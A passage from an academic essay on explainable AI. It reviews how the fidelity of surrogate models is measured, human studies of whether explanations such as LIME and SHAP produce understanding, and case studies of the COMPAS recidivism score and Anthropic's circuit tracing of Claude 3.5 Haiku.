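### Familiar data and new data

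Most of these experiments measure fidelity on cases that resemble the ones used to build the approximation. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) also measured it on real data from a different population. The fidelity of MUSE fell by 21–23% in relative terms, so a fidelity of 80% would drop to about 62%. The fidelity of LIME and SHAP fell somewhat less, probably because they alter the inputs when they build an explanation and so use more than the original data, while MUSE uses only the training data.

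This is a serious problem for anyone who uses an approximation to anticipate failures. A lender most needs to know how its model will behave when the economy changes or when it starts lending in another country, but a fidelity score computed on last year's applicants is least reliable in those conditions.

Simplifying a network's internals, rather than just imitating its outputs, might avoid the problem. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* with Transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They trained some on strings of balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and others to complete computer code. Then they simplified the networks' internal representations using methods common in research on what networks have learned, such as keeping only the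 few directions along which the representations varied most, or grouping similar ones into clusters.

Friedman and colleagues then compared each simplified version with its original on familiar examples and on tests of systematic generalization. Such tests use a kind of example that was held back from training. For instance, a network might be trained on shallowly nested brackets and tested on deeply nested ones. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals more closely on the familiar examples than on the generalization tests. Sometimes the simplified version failed on the new kind of example when the original succeeded, and sometimes it generalized better than the original.

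The second error is probably more dangerous, because a researcher who studied only the simplified version could conclude that the network had learned a general rule about brackets when it had learned something less reliable. The experiments show that an approximation may not match the network on unfamiliar inputs, even when it is built from the network's internals. They used small, controlled tasks, so the size of the gap for a commercial language model remains unknown.

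### Where the measurements now stand

Comparing outputs is still the usual way to test an approximation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists works that do this, starting with Craven and Shavlik. Some researchers calculate fidelity separately for each class, so that they don't overlook failures on a rare class when results on a common one are good. For local approximations, they measure fidelity only near the case being explained. The test in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, uses 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed distance of the case.

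Researchers also use different scales, which makes it hard to say whether approximations have improved since the 1990s. Some count matching decisions, while others measure the numerical gap between the two models' scores, and these can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.50:

| Applicant | Score from *f* | Score from *g* | Squared error | Same decision? |
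|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.0004 | No |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.1225 | Yes |

The approximation *g* does very well on Ana and badly on Ben by the numerical measure. It fails on Ana by the other measure, because she would be told that she qualifies for a loan the lender has refused her. A developer may prefer the numerical measure, but applicants will care more about the decision.

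Some recent work questions the value of a high fidelity score, even when researchers agree on how to measure fidelity. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted approximations to neural networks that predict numbers, using both artificial and real data. He found that an approximation could match a network closely and still lose the extra accuracy that made the network better than simpler models. In several cases, high-fidelity approximations predicted the true values less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data.

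Eshbaugh's result seems to contradict Craven and Shavlik, whose extracted trees were more accurate than ordinary ones. The results probably differ because of how the models are fitted. Trees benefit from the unlimited new cases that a network can label. Linear regression already finds the line with the smallest squared error on its training data, so a line fitted to the network's outputs on the same cases can at best equal it. Eshbaugh's result counts against using an approximation to explain why a network predicts so well, though not against using one to describe the network. This is because the small part of the network's behaviour that the approximation misses may be what gives the network its advantage.

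### What matching outputs cannot show

*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) claims that a high fidelity score ensures that explanations accurately reflect the model's decisions. Bastani and colleagues write that if the approximation is good enough, it "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". A test set can't establish either claim if reflecting a decision includes giving the reasons for it, because when features are correlated, the approximation and the model can make the same predictions for different reasons. Sullivan notes that people can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

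Bastani and his co-authors extracted a 15-node tree from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. A good controller should ignore the cart's position, but the tree's decisions depended on it. The simulation always began from a similar position, so the cart's position and velocity were highly correlated, and both the controller and the tree could use either one. A tree that tested position might therefore have matched a controller that relied entirely on velocity, and the fidelity score would not have revealed the difference.

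Besides computing the score, Bastani and his co-authors wrote questions about the controller's behaviour, including whether it ignored the cart's position. They checked the answers they derived from the tree against the controller itself, and all of them matched. They did the same with the diabetes forest, using questions such as whether quitting smoking would lower a patient's predicted risk. Answers derived from the tree matched the forest on all four questions they checked, while those from a competing list of rules matched on three.

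Four questions are very few, and the right answers don't show that a tree and a forest reach their decisions by the same steps. But this test comes much closer than overall fidelity to what Páez means by understanding, because it checks whether the approximation correctly predicts what would happen if something changed.

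## Experiments on whether people come to understand

Páez judges an approximation by what its users can do with it, so his account needs evidence about those users as well as about how closely an extracted tree's answers match the forest's. A tree that matches the lender's model on 98% of applicants gives a loan officer no understanding if she can't follow it or draws the wrong conclusions from it. In 2019, Páez knew of very few studies of which approximation models people find easiest to understand, and he called for more, with participants of varied expertise.

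### How to measure understanding

Researchers ask participants to predict a model's output, answer "what if" questions about it, spot its errors, make decisions with its help, or rate their own understanding. A participant can score high on any of these measures without understanding the model.

| Measure | Example task | How to succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | Say whether the model will approve a new applicant | Guess the correct decision, because the model is usually right |
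| "What if" questions | Say whether an approval would survive the loss of a guarantor | Always answer "no change", if most changes have no effect |
| Spotting errors | Find out that the model relies on something irrelevant | Guess the fault from the cases alone |
| Better decisions | Approve or refuse loans with the model's help | Copy a model that is more accurate than you are |
| Self-report | Rate your understanding from 1 to 7 | Feel confident |

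Páez's account requires the ability to answer what-if questions, which he treats as the sign that someone understands. It also requires users to know where the approximation is reliable. An experiment should therefore include cases where the tree doesn't match the model, to test whether users trust it less there. Asking participants to predict outputs for new applicants also draws on the ability to answer what-if questions, but it is a weaker test because they can rely on similar earlier cases without knowing which features mattered.

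Understanding a model need not improve decisions. A radiologist might know exactly why a model flagged a scan and still make the diagnosis she would have made without that knowledge. Spotting errors takes knowledge of the world as well as of the model. To see that the lender's model is wrong to favour a district, for example, a person has to know that the district's factory has closed. Self-reports may reflect only a feeling of understanding, which Páez does not consider enough.

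### Simple models that people can read

An approximation is no use to people who can't read it. Several researchers have tested how well people read small models that weren't built to approximate an opaque one. Their results are evidence about whether people can understand a tree or a set of rules, but not about whether reading one helps them understand an opaque model.

In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues gave 51 graduate business students credit-scoring problems, with the scoring model shown as a decision table, a tree of yes-or-no questions, ordinary if-then rules, or "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several weighted features. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables. Páez thinks the study is of limited use because the models were extremely simple and the participants were few and similar to one another. The advantage of tables may disappear in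 larger models, since a table with a column for every combination of answers needs 32 columns for five yes-or-no features and 1,024 for ten.

Huysmans and colleagues also found that people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently as the models grew, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Allahyari and Lavesson, also in 2011, seemed to find the opposite when they asked 100 non-experts which model in each pair was more understandable. The participants preferred trees to lists of rules, and sometimes preferred a larger model to a smaller one.

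These results are compatible, because Huysmans's students had to use the models and the other group only had to judge them. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it.

They then tested plausibility on 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who gave nearly 3,000 judgments. In most experiments, participants saw a short rule and a long one and said which was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. A short mushroom rule might mention only a foul smell, while a long one might list the colour of the veil, the spacing of the gills and three other features. Participants showed no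 general preference for short rules, and on two of the four topics they slightly preferred long ones. The instructions said they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct, so the experiments measured only what people find convincing.

How convincing people find an approximation is a poor guide to whether they should have it. Fürnkranz and his co-authors describe earlier work in which people gave high ratings to the rule that cities which have hosted the summer Olympics are good to live in, and low ratings to one based on how many records and companies a city had produced, though both rules sorted cities well. An accurate account of a strange model will often sound strange. Few people would have found the diabetes tree's branch about nail infections plausible, but it led researchers to a real fault.

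Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how well people use rules. They wrote sets of rules by hand about the meals and medicines that suit various aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367; they excluded the others mainly for failing the practice questions. Participants, who could see the rules throughout, predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong.

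Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. In a loan model, such a concept might be "strained", meaning an income under 30,000 with debts over 10,000. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name than when the rules spelled it out each time, although Lage and her co-authors had expected them to be faster. Shortening a decision tree by naming groups of conditions may therefore make it harder to use.

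None of these complications had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants knew that accuracy mattered most and spent longer on hard questions. But people did worse on what-if questions than on predictions in all six experiments. In the two that varied the length of the rules, the odds of a correct what-if answer were less than a quarter of the odds of a correct prediction. By those figures, someone who got 95% of predictions right would get about 80% of what-if questions right.

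People found what-if questions, the task Páez cares most about, harder than prediction even in very favourable conditions, which is a reason for caution about his view. The rules were the whole system, so they contained no errors of approximation, and everyone in the analysis had passed a practice test. Part of the difference may come from the extra work, since a what-if question involves two situations and a prediction involves only one.

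Shortening a model can also remove information people need. A seven-leaf tree, for example, is easy to read partly because it leaves so much out. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and others that separately varied how complete the explanations of a recommendation system were and whether they contained anything false. The study found that completeness was important for people to form an accurate picture of the system.

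### Finding a fault in an opaque model

In the best-known experiment on explanations of an opaque model, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

Researchers showed ten predictions from a classifier that labeled animals as wolves or huskies to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that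 had influenced each prediction, and answered again.

| Out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of snow, and a second look might have led some of the others to the same idea. The fault was also easy for LIME to reveal, since snow occupies a visible part of the picture. Reliance on the photograph's overall brightness would have been harder to reveal by highlighting patches.

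Even so, the experiment fits poorly with Páez's ranking of methods. He counts LIME as a functional method that gives users only weak generalizations, but most of these students drew a correct general conclusion about the classifier from ten local explanations.

Ribeiro and his co-authors also tested people without training in machine learning. The researchers compared their religion classifier, which relied partly on header words, with a version trained after they had removed many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on messages from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Groups of 100 online workers saw explanations of both versions on six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose the version they expected to do better in the real world. Most chose correctly,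 although they would have chosen the wrong version if they had relied on accuracy on the original messages. They did best with LIME on a varied selection of messages, but a cruder method for finding influential words also worked well.

In a further experiment, workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers were much more accurate on the websites. Páez later listed the ability to fix a model as one sign of understanding it, and these workers had some of that ability. They knew which words should not affect the result, but they didn't need to know how the classifier combined words.

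### Predicting what an opaque model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested prediction and what-if questions with much better controls. Their participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers about two kinds of neural network. One kind judged whether film review excerpts were positive, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year.

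In the prediction test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the what-if test, students saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

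This design blocks two of the shortcuts in the table of measures. The model was right about exactly half of the new cases, so knowing the correct answer did not help predict its output. Half of the alterations changed the output, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, prototype, decision-boundary, and a combination of these four. Anchors gives a rule under which the model nearly always repeats its answer. A prototype explanation shows a similar known case, and a decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that reverses the output. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

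| Explanation | Reviews: change in accuracy (points) | Reviews: rating | Income: change in accuracy (points) | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.8 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | 3.9 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Before seeing any explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. Of the changes in the table, only LIME's 11-point gain on income was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, prototypes also raised accuracy on what-if questions by 9.5 points. But the prototype explanations described a network that itself classifies by comparing inputs with stored cases, so this second gain did not come from an approximation.

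The result for LIME could be due to chance. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons and found two significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. The failures to find an improvement are also uncertain, because there were so few students. For the combined explanations, the results are consistent with anything from a 7-point drop in accuracy on reviews to a 15-point gain.

One of the film reviews shows how an approximation can mislead a careful reader. The model rated the original sentence positive, but rated it negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given five words weights of less than 0.04 each, on top of a baseline score of 0.91, so a student who added up the weights would have expected the rating to stay positive. Students shown the various explanations got only 7 of 13 answers right. LIME only deletes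 words, so it has no weight for a new one such as "devoid". The altered sentence lay outside the region that the explanation described, and a student could not have known this from the list of weights.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen and colleagues gave a version of the prediction task to a learning algorithm instead of a person. With LIME explanations and only 16 training examples, the algorithm was 94% accurate, compared with 82% for Hase and Bansal's students on the income data. This gap is weak evidence that people miss much of the information in an explanation, because the two tests differed. The algorithm received an explanation of each case it had to predict, and a LIME explanation nearly reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal had kept explained cases and test cases separate to prevent this. Their 82% also includes answers to what-if questions.

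### Felt and measured understanding

Psychologists call people's overconfidence in their understanding of how devices work the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), people rated their understanding of everyday devices, tried to explain in writing how they worked, and then rated themselves again, usually lower.

Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who read explanations of opaque models. They showed SHAP scores for individual predictions to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, all without technical training. Participants had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. They thought they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding. This suggests a practical danger in giving people explanations and asking only whether they were clear, since most users' understanding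 will never be tested.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students answered better when they rated an explanation more highly. On the income data, the combined explanations had the second-highest rating and the smallest benefit. But their estimates don't rule out a modest link. For film reviews, the estimates are consistent with anything from a 3-point fall in accuracy to a 5-point rise when a student rated an explanation 5 instead of 4.

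Self-ratings can be accurate. In the experiments with aliens, people rated what-if questions as harder to answer, and they also took longer over them and made more mistakes. But they gave each rating just after trying to use the rules, and the difficulty of a task is easier to judge than whether an explanation has revealed how a system works.

Experts can also be overconfident. Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use SHAP and a tool for building inherently interpretable models that add up one curve per feature (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020). They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists tended to over-trust the tools, as Jude (2020) notes in a summary of the study, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. One of the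 tools displays a model simple enough to read directly, so replacing opaque models with interpretable ones would not by itself prevent such misreadings.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that a misleading approximation can raise people's trust in an opaque model. Some more recent experiments show that an explanation can persuade people even when it contains very little. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose a route on a map that gave the time for each one. The participants then saw an AI agent's recommendation, usually for a longer route, and chose again. Forty-four of them changed their minds at least once, although the explanations they received gave no real reason to prefer the recommended route.

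Two styles of explanation each changed people's minds more than 43% of the time. One was a long, truthful but irrelevant discussion of topics such as traffic signals. The other compared the recommended route only with worse routes. When the researchers instead listed the routes by speed and gave a bad recommendation without an explicit explanation, people changed their minds only 10.7% of the time. None of these explanations was an approximation model, so the experiment doesn't show how often approximations mislead. Mittelstadt and his co-authors want more explanations of why one thing happened instead of another. The experiment complicates that advice, because whoever chooses the alternative has a good deal of power over what the listener concludes.

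In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how they recognise fake product reviews, then had a language model explain a classifier's predictions using the kinds of clue those people had mentioned. In a comparison with 166 participants, people found the written explanations more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy and persuasive than highlighted words.

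Such ratings can't show that participants understood the classifier. The method presents the verdict in terms that users already find sensible, such as whether a review contains details of personal experience, but the classifier may have relied on something else. Páez's worry that explanations will drift towards what users like and expect applies here, as does the rationalization objection. A what-if test would help. If the explanation is that a review looks fake because it lacks personal detail, participants could predict the verdict after someone adds some, and the researchers could run the classifier to check.

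### Making better decisions

Many researchers skip understanding and measure whether explanations improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, in which providing an explanation did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. An average over so many tasks can hide cases where explanations help, so they propose calculating first how much room for improvement a task offers:

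possible gain = score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case − best score without seeing it

The actual effect of an explanation is the difference between people's average scores with and without it. If half of all hotel reviews are fake, someone can classify 50% of them correctly without reading any. If an ideal reader could reach 90%, the possible gain is 40 points. An explanation that raises people's average score from 55% to 65% has an actual effect of 10 points, a quarter of the possible gain.

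Guo and her co-authors applied this to two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and without explanations their judgments captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting words according to LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7. The margins of error for LIME and random highlighting overlap, so most of LIME's benefit may have had nothing to do with the information its weights gave about the model. Perhaps highlighting made people more willing to follow the model's predictions, which would improve their accuracy if the model was better at the task than they were.

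In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than 2 points. People can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations added little to their own judgments. The result is not evidence that participants failed to understand the model, because understanding it could hardly have helped them.

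Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation is no use to an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the model's prediction, because the explanation is calculated from those two things and can't add anything to them. The proof assumes that she knows how cases, predictions, explanations and outcomes are related. A loan applicant doesn't know this, so an explanation can tell her something new about the lender's model. The proof also suggests that if a small tree helps an analyst who could query the model as often as she liked, it helps because her time and memory are limited. This is close to Elgin's reason for thinking that scientists should leave things out of their models.

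### Whether the results count against the pragmatic account

Poor results for an explanation method are consistent with the view that understanding is an ability. If students can't predict the film-review model's outputs after reading LIME's explanations, the pragmatic account implies that they don't understand the model. Strevens, who thinks that understanding requires a correct explanation, could agree and add that LIME's explanations were incorrect. The experiments therefore don't settle whether understanding requires a correct explanation.

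Páez's practical claims are easier to test. LIME's tentative success on the income data and the workers' repair of the religion classifier give some support to his claim that a partly false model can improve people's grasp of an opaque one. There is much less support for his claim that global approximations do this better than local methods. The most encouraging results with people came from LIME, a local method he considers inferior. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite work by Martens and Provost (2014) on classifying documents, which favoured explanations of single decisions over global models. Hase and Bansal didn't test a global tree or a global set of rules, so their results don't show that either would have done worse.

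The studies of readable models suggest that Páez's balance between fidelity and comprehensibility should lean further towards comprehensibility. Suppose a tree gives the right answer to 92% of yes-or-no what-if questions about the lender's model, and a loan officer reads the tree correctly 82% of the time. She will be right when the tree is right and she reads it correctly, or when the tree is wrong and she happens to misread it. If the two kinds of error are independent, her chance of being right is

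(0.92 × 0.82) + (0.08 × 0.18) = 0.77

Raising the tree's fidelity on these questions to 98% would raise her accuracy to 81%. If she instead read the tree correctly 92% of the time, either through training or because she was given a tree that is easier to read, her accuracy would rise to 85% with no improvement in fidelity. A researcher who reports only that the tree is 92% faithful leaves out that its user will be wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

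A direct test of Páez's claim would divide loan officers into three groups. One would study a small tree fitted to the lender's model, another would read LIME explanations of selected decisions, and the third would spend the same time submitting applications of their own choice to the model. All three groups would then answer what-if questions without help, including some about low-income applicants with guarantors, and researchers would check their answers against the lender's model. If the third group did as well as the first, people would not need an approximation model to understand an opaque one. If the first group did better overall but confidently gave wrong answers about guarantors, the tree would have given them a useful general picture without the knowledge of its limits that Páez requires.

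## Two case studies, a recidivism score and a language model

An analyst can run the imaginary lender's model whenever she likes, but people who study real systems often can't. Courts in the United States use a score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is proprietary, so outsiders can't run it. The developers of a large language model can read and change every number in it, but they can't follow what the numbers do together. Researchers have fitted approximation models to both systems.

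### A formula that outsiders could not run

The company Northpointe produced COMPAS. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants filled in a COMPAS questionnaire on arrival in jail. Software turned the answers into several scores, including one for the risk of reoffending and one for violent reoffending. According to ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated the system in 2016, the scores drew on 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

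*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains the statistics behind the investigation, which compared predictions for more than 10,000 Broward County defendants with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have had a high-risk score. This finding doesn't depend on any view about how COMPAS works.

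The reporters also fitted a simple model to the scores themselves. They used logistic regression, which in this case has roughly the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · race + b₂ · sex + b₃ · age + b₄ · criminal history + …

where p is the chance that COMPAS gives a defendant a higher-risk rating. This is an approximation model, with COMPAS as the opaque model *f*. The weight on race favoured white defendants. If two people had the same sex and criminal history, the regression predicted a higher rating for the Black defendant than for the white one. ProPublica took this as evidence that being Black led to a higher score. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis.

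### Race in the approximation and race in the formula

Rudin objects that an approximation can use race even if the score does not, because most such scores rely on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the available data.

Even when the analyst has everyone's age, an approximation can give weight to a feature that the score ignores. Suppose a score depends on nothing but age. It gives 9 points to anyone aged 20 and 3 points to anyone aged 30 or 40. Two groups of 100 people differ in their ages:

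| | Aged 20 | Aged 30 | Aged 40 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 6.6 |
| Group B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 4.2 |

The analyst fits a straight line in age, with an extra term for group, by least squares. The result is

*g* = 7.8 − 3 × (decades over 20) + 0.6 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

So *g* adds 0.6 points for belonging to group A, although the score ignores group. A straight line can't follow the sudden drop between ages 20 and 30. Group membership partly predicts who is young, so the fitting procedure uses it to reduce the error. If the analyst replaces the straight line with the question "is this person under 25?", the fit becomes exact and the weight on group falls to zero.

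Something similar may have happened with COMPAS. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin and two co-authors used public data to infer parts of the formula, and their results contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about it. The score seemed to depend nonlinearly on age, contrary to Northpointe's description. If it does, a regression that assumes a linear relationship with age can give race a misleading weight.

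The article also suggests that officials may often have miscomputed the scores. An approximation can help find such cases, because a defendant with a long criminal record and a very low score stands out. But outsiders can't tell whether someone made a mistake or the formula used an answer that is missing from the public data.

Rudin's objection leaves open whether COMPAS uses race, because a formula that includes race and one that omits it may fit the public records about equally well. Omitting race wouldn't make the score fair to Black defendants, since questions about jobs or past arrests can produce much the same difference. If the software takes race as an input, Northpointe could test whether race itself matters by running the software on pairs of questionnaires that differ only in race. ProPublica couldn't do this, because it had only the combinations of answers that real defendants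 gave.

### Comparing the score with outcomes

Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, chose a question that outsiders have a better chance of answering. They fitted two models to the same defendants, one to imitate the COMPAS score and the other to predict, without using the score, whether each defendant reoffended. Both are generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and can include terms for pairs of features. An auditor can therefore plot the two curves for age together and see where they differ.

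Suppose that, after she has put both models on the same scale, being 19 adds 10 percentage points to the risk in the imitation and 18 in the outcome model. She can then report that, other things being equal, COMPAS treats 19-year-olds as less risky than the records suggest. She doesn't need to know whether the formula includes age, because this treatment may come from their other answers.

However, the comparison is only as reliable as the outcome data, and official records show arrests and charges rather than crimes. If the police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, a score that reproduces this pattern will seem accurate.

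Missing features are another difficulty. If some defendants score higher than the imitation predicts and also reoffend more often than the outcome model predicts, something missing from the data probably affects both scores and reoffending. Tan and colleagues devised a statistical test for missing features, which indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one important input to COMPAS. This is unsurprising, since the scores draw on 137 questions, but it weakens any approximation fitted to those data, whether or not the approximation includes race.

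Some later researchers have explained an imitation of COMPAS instead of the original. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) trained a large collection of decision trees on ProPublica's data to predict who received a low-risk score, then calculated SHAP values for the trees. Given one defendant with a low-risk score and one without, the imitation ranked them correctly 83% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers randomly shuffled the race entries among the defendants. This is a sensible check on how much race contributes to the imitation's output, but it can't show whether race is part of the COMPAS formula or only helps the trees guess at answers missing from the data.

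COMPAS supports Páez's claim that approximation models are necessary better than most cases do. Outsiders couldn't query the software, so they couldn't search for counterfactuals or run LIME on it. Fitting a model to past scores was almost their only way to study how COMPAS treated particular features. But without query access, they also couldn't test their approximations on invented defendants or say where the approximations failed, as Páez requires. His argument also depends on complexity, whereas the obstacle with COMPAS was secrecy. People might have been able to read the formula if Northpointe had published it.

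### Rebuilding part of a language model

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Its network has two main types of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to approximate the MLP layers themselves, not only the network's final output. They call the result a replacement model. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

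The original units in an MLP layer are hard to read because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a large set of new units, which they call *features*, in the hope that each will respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. Each feature reads the network's internal state x at one layer. Its activation is

a = w · x if that is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

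where w is a list of weights that the feature acquires in training. An active feature then contributes to the predicted output of the MLP at its own layer and at every later one. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

Here y is the actual output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the total of the features' contributions to it, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The sum runs over all the layers. As in LIME's objective, one term measures mismatch and the other discourages complexity.

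The largest feature set for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token. The average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

The researchers then ran the network with the features replacing the MLP layers, leaving the attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The result is far better than guessing, but a model that chooses a different token in half of these cases is still a poor substitute. Small errors in early layers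 change the inputs to later ones and so build up.

To study a single prompt (the text the model has to continue), Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They run the original network on the prompt, record the difference between each layer's true output and the features' reconstruction of it, and add this difference back as a fixed *error term*. They also fix the attention patterns, which govern how much information each position receives from the others, at their values in the original network. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

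This agreement is automatic, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Suppose one number in a layer's output is 7.0 and the features give 6.1. Adding an error term of 0.9 makes the corrected version exactly match the original. The researcher then changes something earlier in the network, which lowers the true value to 4.0. If the features now give 5.5, the corrected version still adds 0.9 and gets 6.4 instead of 4.0.

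### Tracing one answer

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, the error terms and earlier features. For an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t*,

contribution of *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The researchers work backwards from one output token, calculate these contributions and draw them as a network of nodes and arrows, which they call an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they delete the parts with the least influence on the output. The amount they delete involves the same kind of compromise as the size of a decision tree. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the initials of an invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group:

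| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for. The rest comes from error terms or from parts the researchers deleted. The researchers then name the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features that seem to have the same function.

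*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised this answer or first identified the state as Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

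The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed features that favour naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

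This is good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step for this prompt. An approximation fitted only to Haiku's answers could not have provided this evidence, because the output is "Austin" whether Haiku memorised the answer or worked it out.

More surprisingly, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. Some features track the approximate size of the sum and others track its last digit, and together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, with only the last digit wrong. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. They warn against reading too much into such answers. Adding 9 to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer, but adding 6 to itself would have made the second answer 92.

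### How faithful the traces are

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is nearly guaranteed. If a graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, because A's contribution is part of the sum that determines B and the attention patterns stay fixed. The informative tests measure the later effects of suppressing A, when B affects C and C affects the answer.

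The researchers also had some freedom in choosing their interventions. They typically tried several layers and used the one where the effect was largest. Switching features off was often not enough to change an answer, and the researchers had to push them well below zero. A successful intervention shows that the features can move the answer in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence of how much those features contribute when the model runs without intervention.

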